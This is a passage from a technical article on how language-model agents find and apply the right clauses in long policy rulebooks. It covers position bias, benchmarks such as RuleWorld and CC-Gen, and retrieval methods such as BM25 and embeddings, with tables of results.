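| YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k | 35.8% | 47.2% | 70.7% |

For the first model, a single sort moved the right document almost to the end and solved most of the problem. The second model's attention was so biased toward recent text that it was a poor guide to relevance. Tang and colleagues estimated this bias and divided the attention scores by it before sorting once. This raised the model's score to 55.8%, still well below its score with five sorts. They chose the settings for this correction on the same questions they used to test it, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

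Sorting works better for separate documents than for a rulebook. Moving a clause out of its section separates it from its heading, and the model may give a definition little attention until it has read the exception that depends on that definition. Sorting also requires the model's attention weights, which companies that sell access to their models don't normally provide.

Another repair is to train the model further. Ma and colleagues gave a model only the passage with the answer and recorded its response. They then trained it to give the same response when that passage was placed at random among 19 others in shuffled order. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output under easier conditions. Training Vicuna-7B this way took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives accuracy on 735 questions set aside for the final test.

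| Position of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.0% | 49.1% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 58.0% |
| After training | 55.1% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% | 65.7% |

The average score rose from 52.0% to 60.7%, and the score at the worst position rose from 46.7% to 55.1%. The dip in the middle is gone, but the curve still isn't flat because the model now does best at the end. The method also raised the average and worst-position scores of five other models of up to 32 billion parameters, but one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 1.5 points on a broad set of long-text tasks after the training.

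Ma and colleagues report results for the worst position, which is a more useful guarantee because a shop can't choose which clause the next customer will need. A flatter curve doesn't provide that guarantee, since a method can flatten the curve by making the best positions worse. A higher average doesn't either. One rival method, which trained the model to attend to the right passage, raised its average from 56.6% to 63.4% on the development questions, but its worst position fell from 51.3% to 46.7%.

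Some fixes only require changing the prompt. The causal mask prevents a model from using later text when it processes earlier text, so if the rulebook comes before the customer's message, the model processes each clause without any information about the case. Putting the question before the text as well as after it might therefore help. In the 2023 experiments, this made accuracy on the identifier task almost perfect but changed little when models answered questions from passages, and it deepened the dip for Vicuna-7B.

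Having the model copy out the relevant text first has better support. Du and colleagues had models recite the facts and then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contained only the recited text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, Mistral-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a standard long-text test. An agent using this method would quote the applicable clauses and then decide from the quotations. If it failed to quote an exception, it would not see that exception when deciding, so developers should compare the quoted clauses with the gold rules before they rely on the method.

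### Moving a clause in one's own rulebook

A developer can measure the effect of position by running the same cases with an important clause in different places. In the earphones example, clause 6.3 could go at the beginning, a quarter of the way through, in the middle, three quarters of the way through and at the end. The facts, the wording and the total length stay the same.

Moving a clause can accidentally change what the rulebook means. Clause 9.2 refers to section 6 by number, so the tester should move the whole section with its heading and keep its number. Section 6 may also be more noticeable to the model just because it is out of order after section 1. To check for this, the tester can move an unrelated section to the same place in another run. If a policy gives priority to whichever clause comes later, the tester must keep the competing clauses in their original order.

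The most demanding version of the test swaps the positions of an applicable rule and its closest distractor. For example, an agent handles the same request twice, in which a private customer returns a sealed kettle after 20 days. Clause 5.1 is near the beginning and clause 4.1 is in the middle the first time, and they are swapped the second time. If the agent grants the refund in one arrangement and refuses it in the other, it is choosing partly by position.

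The scores should cover whether the agent used the clause as well as whether the outcome was right. If the model has to pick the applicable clause from a lettered list, the tester also has to vary which letter marks the right answer. On Chinese multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on that letter, a far larger effect than its 2.7 points with Chinese documents.

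Small tests exaggerate the effect of position. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $p$ wherever the clause stands, and the tester runs $n$ cases at each of five positions. If the runs are independent, the best and worst positions will still differ by chance, on average by about

$$2.33\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a success rate of 80% and 100 cases, the gap expected by chance between the best and worst positions is 9 points. With 500 cases, it is about 4 points, so GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English may be mostly due to chance. Using the same cases at every position, as Li and colleagues did, reduces the chance gap but doesn't remove it. A simple safeguard is to find the worst position with half of the cases and confirm it with the other half.

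To test length separately, the tester removes unrelated sections to shrink the rulebook from 100 pages to 50 and then to 25, keeping the applicable clauses at the same relative positions. Another run can keep the full rulebook and insert a long but harmless record of tool results before the customer's final request. If accuracy drops only in that run, rearranging the clauses is unlikely to help much, and the developer should first try showing the relevant section again just before the agent decides.

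## Choosing among many rules that resemble or depend on one another

Selection errors also occur in short prompts with the applicable clause in a good position, because the other clauses compete with it. A model's attention divides a fixed total among everything in view. Suppose the right clause scores $\delta$ points higher than each of $N$ rivals. Its share of the attention is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + N e^{-\delta}}$$

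With a lead of 5 points, the clause gets 60% of the attention among 100 rivals but only 13% among 1,000. Models have many layers and can rule out rivals in stages, so these shares don't predict accuracy. But they show how a lead that is large enough in a short policy can be too small in a long one.

When rules are worded similarly, the applicable rule starts with a smaller lead over the others. For example, clauses 4.1 and 5.1 of the refund policy fit a refund request almost equally well. Such similarity may help explain why, in RuleArena, irrelevant tax forms did more harm than meaningless text did.

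Other clauses are easy to miss because their relevance depends on the result of another clause. In the earphones case, clause 9.2 becomes relevant only once the agent has noticed that clauses 4.1 and 6.3 give different results. An agent that reads the policy once, looking for clauses that fit the message, has no reason to consider 9.2.

### RuleWorld: a thousand invented rules

In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduced RuleWorld, a large-scale test of rule selection. A program generated 4.94 million invented rules, for example that a tiny cat has four strong horns, or that anyone in a desert becomes slightly disappointed. General knowledge doesn't help with such rules. Each is written in both ordinary English and logical form. None has exceptions, and no two conflict.

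The questions come in three types:

- **Single** questions need one rule, such as how many mystic flames a huge goat has.
- **Parallel** questions combine several unrelated questions in one sentence and need two to eight rules in total.
- **Chained** questions have two to four steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

One chained question is how many muddy livers a medium duck has after a huge cat believes it. Under the rules, when someone believes an animal, that animal enters the royal court, which makes it severely depressed. Severe depression gives it two eternal souls, and each soul it gains brings three muddy livers. The duck starts with ten muddy livers, so the answer is 16. The question doesn't mention the court, depression or souls, so a model has to apply the earlier rules before it can recognise that the later ones are relevant.

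The researchers put all the rules in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on questions in logical form, with 100 rules and with 1,000. Answers to parallel questions get partial credit for each correct part.

| Model | Single, 100 | Single, 1,000 | Parallel, 100 | Parallel, 1,000 | Chained, 100 | Chained, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80% | 58% | 88% | 53% | 70% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86% | 88% | 92% | 78% | 54% | 35% |
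| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 96% | 90% | 76% | 41% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% | 94% | 86% | 46% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 90% | 91% | 71% | 51% |

Most of the models did about as well on single questions with 1,000 rules as with 100, probably because the right rule repeats the words of the question. Chained questions were harder even with the fewest rules, and every model got worse at them as rules were added. Scores on chained questions also fell in ordinary English, from 73% to 47% for GPT-5.5 and from 87% to 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

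Occasional mistakes can't explain scores this low. If GPT-5.5 handled each rule correctly 98% of the time, it would complete a chain of five rules about 90% of the time. With 1,000 rules, it got only 21.5% of the four-step chains right.

Not all of these failures are selection errors. Yu and colleagues describe three failed runs, each of which went wrong differently. In one, the model found the rule for how many ashen frosts a fox starts with but missed the chain of rules that removes six of them, which is a selection error. In another, the model found every rule but counted three new fins as one, which is an execution error.

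The third run was on the duck question. One rule makes the duck "get" souls, while the next applies when an animal "gains" one. The model distinguished between the two verbs, applied the rules strictly as worded, and answered 10. Yu and colleagues count this as an error, but a lawyer might defend such a strict reading in a contract. If many chains contain such pairs of verbs, the chained scores partly measure how loosely a model interprets wording, which could partly explain why GPT-5.5 scored only 46% with 100 rules.

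Small differences in the scores also deserve little weight. With 100 rules in logical form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52% on two-step chains and 97.5% on three-step chains, even though longer chains should be harder.

The researchers also ran the gold-rule condition on Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, which averaged between 74% and 90% across all question types. The same models averaged 77% to 88% with 100 rules and 46% to 67% with 1,000. Scores therefore changed little between the gold rules alone and 100 rules, and most of the drop came with the next 900. Those 900 rules also made the prompt about ten times longer, and without a test that uses neutral filler in their place, nobody can separate the effect of length from that of competition between rules.

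### DynaRule: looking up the rules again at each step

Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy, DynaRule, which trains a model's attention to look up rules again whenever the reasoning reaches a new step. They applied it to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It works as follows:

1. A separate model converts each rule into two lists of numbers, a key that represents the whole rule and a value that represents its conclusion. Small trained adapters translate both into the form that the main model's attention uses. Each rule then takes up one entry in the model's working memory instead of a line of text in the prompt.
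2. The researchers find the layer of the model that focuses most sharply on a few rules. If $\alpha_m$ is the share of attention that goes to rule $m$ out of $M$ rules, they choose the layer with the lowest average entropy, $H = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \log \alpha_m$. Entropy is zero when one rule gets all the attention and highest when every rule gets an equal share.
3. In the training examples, a special search marker stands before each new step of the answer. Training rewards the marker for attending to the rules that this step needs and penalises attention to other rules, including those that belong to other steps.
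4. In use, the model writes the marker itself when it needs another rule. The software compares the model's state at that point with the key of every rule and replaces the rules in memory with the 100 best matches.

On the duck question, the model can search for the effects of depression once it finds that the duck is depressed. With 1,000 rules, DynaRule answered 71% of the chained questions correctly in logical form and 72% in English. The same small model with the rules in its prompt got 11% and 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models, got 51% and 64%.

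DynaRule had an advantage over Claude in this comparison because it had trained on 111,200 RuleWorld questions. The test questions were new, but the rules came from the same pool, and the training answers taught the model the test's conventions, including that getting a soul counts as gaining one. To check whether DynaRule had just memorised the rules, the researchers tested it on rules it had never seen. With 10,000 rules, its average score was 50%, a fairly small drop from 57% on the familiar ones, though the same program had generated both sets of rules.

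With 10,000 rules, DynaRule still got only 14% of the four-step chains right in logical form and 24% in English. Averaged over all question types, it ranked the needed rules at the top 86% of the time in logical form and 90% in English, but it did so less often at later steps, and missing one rule is enough to break a chain.

To use the method, a company would also need access to the model's internals and training examples that identify the gold rules for every step. The method compresses each rule into a single key and value, which loses information, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The loss would probably be greater for a baggage clause, which can have a hundred words and several conditions, than for a RuleWorld rule, which has about ten words.

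### Nested conditions in policy documents

In real policies, a single clause can contain many competing rules. An airline's baggage allowance might depend first on the passenger's membership tier and then on the cabin, which gives nine slightly different allowances for three tiers and three cabins. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, studied how much such nesting matters. Their generator, CC-Gen, writes artificial policies along with matching databases, tools and requests. It controls four levels of complexity:

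- **Environment:** how many databases the agent can consult.
- **Task:** how many tasks the policy defines and how many values the agent must work out for each.
- **Workflow:** how deeply the conditions for working out a value are nested.
- **Query:** what special requirements the user's request contains.

The number of databases had little effect. Qwen3-8B completed 91% of tasks with three databases and 88% with ten. Adding tasks to the policy lowered success gradually, while nesting conditions more deeply lowered it sharply. The researchers let the fourth level vary at random. The table gives two models' success rates by the number of tasks in the policy and the depth of the conditions.

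| Model | Tasks | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 82% | 62% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12 | 71% | 25% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 75% | 35% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 | 47% | 3% | 0% |

In the 12-task policies, each task also requires 12 values, and a single wrong value fails the run. This strict scoring explains only part of the drop. When the conditions in such a policy went from one level to two, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 60% to 2%, and the share of individual values it got right also fell, from 77% to 30%.

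The experiment doesn't test rule selection alone, though. Many CC-Gen rules require calculating an average, a remainder or the sum of the even numbers in a list, so some of the failures are probably calculation errors.

Liu and colleagues sort the clauses of real policies into facts to remember, general rules of behaviour, simple conditions and complex conditions. They consider complex conditions the hardest, and give an example from τ-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 looked up a customer and found they were a silver member, yet charged them $50 for a single checked bag in economy. Economy passengers in every tier get at least one free bag, so choosing the wrong tier can't explain the charge. The agent seems to have used the price of an extra bag without first applying the allowance.

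Models also struggle with conditions in the instructions that developers write for real agents. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combines the system prompts of 50 agents with realistic requests to make 707 test instructions, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Fifteen models followed 46% to 60% of the plainly stated constraints, but only 24% to 42% of the conditional ones, such as a requirement to include a certain word if the answer exceeds 100 words.

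The researchers scored a conditional constraint only when its condition was met, so the low figures mean that models failed to act on rules that applied. The figures don't measure how often models followed a rule whose condition was not met.

No model followed every constraint in more than 27.2% of the instructions. The model o1-mini followed 59.8% of individual constraints. If its failures were independent, it would have satisfied 12 constraints at once only about 0.2% of the time, but it followed 26.9% of the instructions perfectly. Failures evidently cluster in certain prompts, so an average score per constraint is a poor guide to how an agent will do with a particular rulebook.

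AgentIF tested models from 2024 and 2025, and CC-Gen tested models of similar age. Newer models would probably score higher on both.

### Training a policy into the model

Liu and colleagues also tried training models on the policy's contents, so that the prompt only had to mention the policy's number. This is attractive mainly because company policies can reach about 50,000 tokens, which the model otherwise has to process with every request.

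The method first has a model sort the policy's clauses into the four types. The model then writes paraphrases of every clause and questions about it, examples of good conduct for the rules of behaviour, and thousands of simulated cases for the conditions. The model trains on this material, then on complete worked examples of the tasks.

The table gives success rates on five-task policies with three levels of conditions, after training on 30,000 worked examples.

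| Model | Policy in the prompt | Worked examples only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 52% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% | 36% | 47% |

Training greatly improved the weaker model, but the stronger one did slightly worse after training than when it read the policy. When Qwen3-32B trained on its own reasoning instead of the researchers' worked reasoning, it reached 58%. On τ-bench's shop tasks, which the researchers simplified to a single request, the full method raised its success rate from 27.0% to 28.7% and shortened the input by about a third. On the artificial policies, the method shortened the input by up to 97.3%.

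The trained models performed poorly when the rules changed. When the researchers told the trained Qwen3-32B in the prompt that parts of its policy had changed, much as a shop might announce longer return periods in December, its success rate was at most 25%. When they replaced the whole policy and put the full text of the new one in the prompt, it was at most 8%. The untrained model scored 53% with a policy in its prompt. A company that revises its rules every few months would therefore have to retrain the model each time or risk failures under the new rules.

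### Customs codes: real rules with exceptions

*HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tariff rules by asking them to give a product the ten-digit code that customs authorities use to set duties. The first two digits identify a broad chapter, the next two a heading within it, and the following two a subheading. The last four are specific to a country. The rules contain vague terms and exceptions. For example, some headings exclude articles that belong to another heading.

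The test has 632 products from a large online shop. Human experts get 95% of the codes right. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5 and could search the web and view product images, got 46.8% right. The second row of figures is calculated from the first. For each level, it gives the share of products the agent got right out of those it had right at the level before.

| | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits | 8 digits | 10 digits |
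|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct so far | 82.1% | 72.1% | 62.4% | 52.4% | 46.8% |
| Correct, given the previous level | – | 88% | 87% | 84% | 89% |

The low final score comes from errors that accumulate across five levels. The agent chose correctly between 82% and 89% of the time at each level, so it misclassified more than half the products overall. An early mistake can't be corrected at a later level, because none of the rules in the wrong chapter apply to the product. Lan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in the published version of *HSCodeComp*, found that agents tend to settle on a broad category too early and that long reasoning often drifted away from the right answer.

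Yang and colleagues gave three agents the written principles for applying the tariff rules that experts had followed when labelling the products. One agent's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 43.8%, another's rose from 41.3% to 43.0%, and the third's didn't change. With 632 products, differences of this size could be due to chance. The guidance apparently did not make the agents much better at choosing a rule.

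These scores include search errors because the agents had to look up much of the material themselves. Without any tools, GPT-5 got 29.3%. Missing facts also lowered the scores. The product descriptions are messy, and letting the best agent see the images raised its score by four points.

### How many instructions a model can follow at once

Other tests measure how many instructions a model can follow in a single answer. The best known is IFScale (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025), which gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a certain keyword in the text. According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), the strongest models held steady up to a point and then declined more sharply. That paper repeats the exercise with 10 to 160 rules, and also varies the format of the rules and whether they appear in the system prompt or the user's message.

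If a test requires a model to follow every instruction, scores will fall somewhat as instructions are added, because a model that follows each of 50 independent instructions 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of following them all. Only a fall in the success rate per instruction is evidence of overload. The mix of instructions must also stay the same, because some are hard even alone. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o was given single instructions and always avoided commas, but met one kind of character limit only 62% of the time.

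Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, gave models up to ten instructions and scored how much the instructions conflicted. They found that growing conflict was an important reason performance fell as they added instructions.

These tests barely measure whether a model can select the right rule, because every instruction applies to every answer. In a rulebook, perhaps four of the hundreds of clauses the model sees apply. A model could include 200 keywords without a mistake and still refund the earphones under clause 4.1, because the keyword test never requires it to disregard a rule.

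### From invented rules to real rulebooks

RuleWorld's rules are invented, so models cannot answer from memory. Inventing the rules also makes the gold rules certain, because the program that built each question recorded which rules it used.

RuleWorld's rules have no exceptions, which probably makes them easier to apply than the rules in a real rulebook. A model that finds a rule whose condition is met can apply it at once. An agent with the earphones case has to keep looking after it finds clause 4.1, and RuleWorld doesn't test whether a model does that. It also doesn't test precedence clauses, because no two of its rules conflict.

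RuleWorld is harder in other ways. A handbook groups its rules under headings, and its clauses make sense together. An agent that reads about returns can guess that there may be special terms for opened goods and look for them, but it could not guess RuleWorld's rule that the royal court causes depression. Real cases may also need fewer steps than RuleWorld's longest chains, although the earphones case does involve a short chain.

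RuleWorld's percentages therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts for a company's policy. Models did much worse when one choice depended on the result of another than when they could make each choice directly from the question. This pattern is more trustworthy than the percentages because CC-Gen and HSCodeComp found similar results with very different rules.

A developer can check for this pattern in their own rulebook by marking, for each test case, which gold rules the customer's message points to and which become relevant only through another clause, then calculating recall separately for the two groups. If recall is much lower for the second group, the agent may do better by going back to the rulebook after each intermediate conclusion. To test exceptions, the developer can run the same case with and without the exception. An agent that offers $80 for the earphones both times has overlooked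 or misread clause 6.3.

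## Retrieving clauses from a policy collection with a search system

When a rulebook is too long or too expensive to include in every prompt, a developer can use a search system to pick out the passages that look relevant to the case. This makes the prompt much shorter and keeps out most distractor rules, but it makes search errors possible.

### From a customer's message to the top k passages

Systems for retrieval-augmented generation differ in detail, but a full one works roughly like this:

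1. **Split the documents.** Software cuts the rulebook into passages, typically of a few hundred tokens.
2. **Search by keyword.** A formula called BM25 ranks the passages by the words they share with the query.
3. **Search by embedding.** An embedding model converts the query and every passage into lists of numbers, known as embeddings. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the system can match "headphones" to "earphones". It usually ranks passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction.
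4. **Merge the two rankings** into one.
5. **Rerank the best candidates.** A slower model reads the query together with each of the top 50 or so passages and scores each pair.
6. **Fill the prompt.** The system gives the model the k highest-ranked passages. Researchers often use ten.

The BM25 score of a passage is a sum over the words $w$ of the query:

$$\sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f_w\,(k_1+1)}{f_w + k_1\left(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar\ell\right)}$$

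Here $f_w$ is how often the word $w$ occurs in the passage, $\text{idf}(w)$ is larger for rarer words, $\ell/\bar\ell$ is the passage's length relative to the average, and $k_1$ and $b$ are settings. A word missing from the passage adds nothing.

Keyword search is good at finding exact terms such as product names and rule numbers, but it can't match paraphrases. *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (2025) adds embedding search because regulations often use different terms for the same concept. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by dividing each score by the highest score for that query and taking a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the embedding score.

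Suppose the customer with the earphones writes: "Can I get a refund on these earphones? They came 20 days ago. I only took them out of the box to see the colour." Leaving aside small words such as "the", keyword search finds these matches:

| Clause | Words shared with the message |
|---|---|
| 6.3 (opened earphones) | earphones, refund |
| 4.1 (30 days, private customers) | days, refund |
| 5.1 (14 days, business customers) | days, refund |
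| 1.4 (definition of "opened") | none |
| 9.2 (section 6 prevails) | none |

Clause 6.3 ranks first because "earphones" is a rare word. Clauses 4.1 and 5.1 tie because they have the same matching words and length. With k set to three, the prompt contains two applicable clauses and a distractor rule.

Embedding search might find clause 1.4, because taking something out of its box is close in meaning to breaking its seal. It is unlikely to find clause 9.2, which contains only section numbers. A reranker doesn't solve this, because it processes the message with one passage at a time and so can't detect that clauses 4.1 and 6.3 conflict.

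### Why similar wording is a poor guide to the applicable rule

Customers describe facts, while rules are written in categories. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this difference matters, using two tests built from American law. Bar Exam QA has 3,010 exam questions, each with a short story about a legal dispute, and about 857,000 passages, mostly from court decisions. Housing Statute QA has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about eviction law in a particular state, and 1.8 million passages from statutes. Legally trained people identified the passages that support each answer.

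The word overlap between a question and its supporting passage, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.07 in Bar Exam QA and 0.09 in Housing Statute QA, compared with 0.27 in Natural Questions, a standard test based on Google searches. BM25 put the right passage in its top ten for 40% of the questions in Natural Questions but only 5% of those in Bar Exam QA, although Natural Questions has the larger collection of passages. E5-mistral, the best embedding model that Zheng and colleagues tried, put the right passage in its top ten for 15% of the Bar Exam QA questions.

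Abstract rules are similarly hard to retrieve. In RuleWorld, the test with invented rules, Yu and colleagues found that the strongest competing method trailed DynaRule by more than 60 points at finding the right rules among 10,000.

The opposite problem is text that matches well but doesn't apply. Deußer and colleagues point out that provisions in different chapters of a rulebook often have nearly identical wording but differ in scope or exemptions. When they checked for accidental overlap between their training and evaluation questions, an embedding model flagged 139 pairs as near-duplicates, but on inspection these concerned separate obligations with similar wording.

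*Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) describes retrievers that choose passages from the wrong document because the text resembles the query. A shop with a separate refund policy for each country would be prone to this error.

Old versions of a rule are an extreme case. If the shop extends returns to 60 days in December and leaves the old clause 4.1 in the collection, the two texts may differ by one number. Nothing in the customer's message indicates which is current, so a better embedding model won't fix this. The developer can instead store the dates on which each clause was in force and filter by date before searching.

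### The arithmetic of needing every clause

If a retriever finds each applicable clause with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all n of them with probability $0.9^n$. That is 66% for the four clauses in the earphones case, 59% for a case with five and about 14% for a case with nineteen. To find all nineteen in 90% of cases, the retriever would have to find each clause 99.4% of the time.

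In practice, the search system doesn't retrieve each clause independently of the others. If it retrieves each of the five clauses in 90% of cases, it would retrieve the full set in 90% of cases if it always found or missed them together, but in only 50% if it never missed more than one at a time. Assuming the same probability for every clause is also a simplification, because exceptions and definitions are harder to find than general rules.

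Many search tests instead measure how high the first relevant passage ranks. A common measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by that rank over all queries. A retriever that puts clause 6.3 first and misses the other three gets a perfect 1. Another that ranks all four clauses third to sixth gets 0.33, although it gives the agent everything it needs. The measure suits web search, where one good page is often enough. For rulebooks, a better measure is how often the full set of gold rules reaches the prompt.

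Retrieval scores on Housing Statute QA depend heavily on the measure used. The table gives the share of questions for which the top ten results contained at least one of the listed statutes, and the share for which they contained all of them.

| Retriever | At least one | All |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 41% | 18% |
| E5-large | 51% | 24% |
| E5-mistral | 65% | 36% |

The figures for the full set are somewhat too pessimistic. Zheng and colleagues made many of the questions by splitting multiple-choice questions into several yes-or-no questions, so some of the statutes listed for a question may be relevant only to another part of the original.

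Ju and Lee (2026), in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, used retrieval of the full set of gold articles for a question as a main measure. Their test, RegOps-Bench, uses 12 Korean documents containing 718 articles. The documents range from acts of parliament to a staff manual, and most concern publicly funded research. A language model expanded 56 real questions from a funding agency into 231 at four levels of difficulty. The table shows how often the top ten results contained every gold article. RefWalk, Ju and Lee's own system, also follows citations between documents.

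| Level | Questions | Embedding search | RefWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article, no conditions | 48 | 85% | 90% |
| Conditional, or at least two articles | 81 | 48% | 59% |
| Several steps or documents | 45 | 13% | 20% |
| Several steps or documents, and conditional | 57 | 5% | 11% |

At the hardest level, embedding search found the full gold set of clauses for three of the 57 questions, and RefWalk found it for six. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because fixed rules determined part of each gold set. For example, the rules added the clause on prior approval for every question centred on exceptions, though a reader might not always need it.

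Reranking the results of embedding search raised their score from 45.8 to 53.8 out of 100 on a standard measure that rewards placing relevant passages near the top. But the share of questions with a full set rose only from 38.5% to 39.0%, which is one more question out of 231.

### Tests in which one passage is usually enough

Search systems score higher on tests whose questions rarely need several clauses. *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ObliQA, a test built from 40 rulebook documents of Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, totalling 640,000 words. GPT-4 wrote its 27,869 questions from selected passages, and 76% of them have only one passage marked as correct. BM25, a keyword search method, had a recall of 76.1% in its top ten results, and the best embedding model had 79.5%. Because GPT-4 saw the passages while writing the questions, the questions probably share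 more wording with them than a real customer's message would.

Deußer and colleagues found that ObliQA's training and test questions come from overlapping sets of documents, which can inflate the scores of retrievers trained on it. When they split the questions again so that no document appeared in both the training and test sets, recall in the top ten results was 67.8% for BM25 and 75.8% for E5-large.

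Their own retriever started from LegalBERT, a model trained on legal text. LegalBERT alone found only 25.6% of the gold passages, so legal training was evidently not enough to make it good at search. Training it to match questions to passages raised the share to 73.2%, and adding BM25 raised it to 77.4%. The new division also removed 989 question–passage pairs belonging to questions that need several passages, so the test now resembles cases like the earphones even less.

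Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, wrote 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, deliberately avoiding the wording of the passages that answer them. The collection has 4,876 passages. They combined three embedding models with two language models:

| Embedding model | Right passage retrieved | Correct answers (GPT-5.2) | Correct answers (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
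| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 93% | 95% |
| OpenAI Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 76% | 77% |
| Google Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 73% | 75% |

Changing the embedding model affected the results far more than changing the language model. Butler and Butler work for Isaacus, which makes the best-performing embedding model, so an independent repetition would be useful. Their figures don't show a strict ceiling, although they conclude that retrieval "sets the ceiling" for many such systems. With OpenAI's embeddings, Gemini answered 77 questions correctly, but the search had found the right passage for only 52. In at least 25 cases, Gemini must have drawn on other passages or on its training.

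Other passages may explain this, because legal texts often state the same point in several places. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test with 532 questions on Canadian case law, found that standard scoring penalises systems for retrieving relevant documents that the answer key doesn't list. A company's rulebook has less of this repetition. If only clause 1.4 defines "opened", a system that misses that clause can't find the definition elsewhere.

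### How many passages to retrieve

Raising k is the simplest way to find more of the applicable rules. Pipitone and Houir Alami (2024) measured the effect on contracts and privacy policies in *LegalBench-RAG*. The full test has 6,858 questions on 714 documents, and they ran their experiments on 776 of the questions. The table gives recall for the easiest and hardest of the four collections, then average recall and precision over all four.

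| k | Recall, privacy policies | Recall, merger agreements | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2% | 5% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 28% | 5% | 17% | 5.8% |
| 16 | 55% | 13% | 37% | 3.1% |
| 64 | 84% | 28% | 62% | 1.5% |

When the search returned 64 passages, almost 99% of the retrieved text was irrelevant, and the search still missed most of the relevant text in the merger agreements. It did this badly even though each question named the document to search and needed only that document, which is more help than a customer usually gives. The paper also compares two ways of splitting documents and concludes that a reranker made results worse. Those comparisons are hard to trust because the paper reports almost identical figures for two different set-ups.

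A larger k also uses more tokens. In Housing Statute QA, E5-mistral retrieved all the relevant statutes for 36% of questions when k was 10 and 69% when k was 100. At the average length of a statute passage, that increase in k raises the retrieved text from about 3,500 tokens to 35,000. The extra passages are also selected for similarity to the query, so they include many distractor rules. A developer who raises k may replace search errors with selection errors and should measure both.

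Some systems shorten the list instead. The system by Deußer and colleagues drops every passage that scores below 0.7 and discards the rest of the list after a sudden fall in scores. This removes irrelevant passages, but in the refund case the definition and the precedence clause would probably score low and be removed too.

### Passage size and position

Small passages match queries precisely but lose the surrounding context. A passage that contains only "the shop gives store credit for half the purchase price" doesn't show that the rule concerns opened earphones. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) notes that larger passages keep more context, and repeats some text across neighbouring passages so that a sentence at the boundary appears in full in at least one of them.

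Another remedy is to label each passage. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* adds a short summary of the whole document to every passage, which helps the search system tell similar documents apart. *StrucChunk* (2026) instead adds the passage's place in the document, such as "Refund policy, section 6, Opened and used goods", which software can take from the headings without a language model. The method also splits documents along their structure, which let it cover every section of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, with 40.3% fewer passages than a standard splitter. Fewer passages make the index smaller, but this doesn't by itself show that the method finds the right clause more often.

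Very large passages also have a drawback because an embedding doesn't represent all parts of a long text equally. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and varied their order. They compared the embedding of the whole document with the embedding of each article alone. In both models they tested, the article placed first was represented best, and the second and third were often represented worst. The effect was weaker in English than in German, Italian, Korean or Hindi.

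In one of the models, the token that serves as the document's embedding attended most to the beginning of the text. Dividing the text into blocks of 128 tokens and forcing that token to attend equally to each block made the later articles more visible in the embedding. This required a second pass through the model but no retraining.

The experiment measured similarity rather than search success, and a policy section is more coherent than a string of unrelated articles. Still, drafters often put exceptions at the end of a section, and a single embedding of the whole section may barely reflect them. A sensible compromise is to search individual clauses and then give the model the entire section around each match.

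### Rewriting the query

The system can also restate the customer's facts in the kind of language rules use before it searches. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 identify the legal issue in each question and write a rule that might govern it, then added this text to the query. BM25's recall in the top ten rose from 5% to 11% on the bar exam and from 41% to 51% on housing law. Only paraphrasing the question didn't help. The strongest embedding model gained little from the generated rules. Its recall rose from 65% to 69% on housing law and fell from 15% to 14% on the bar exam.

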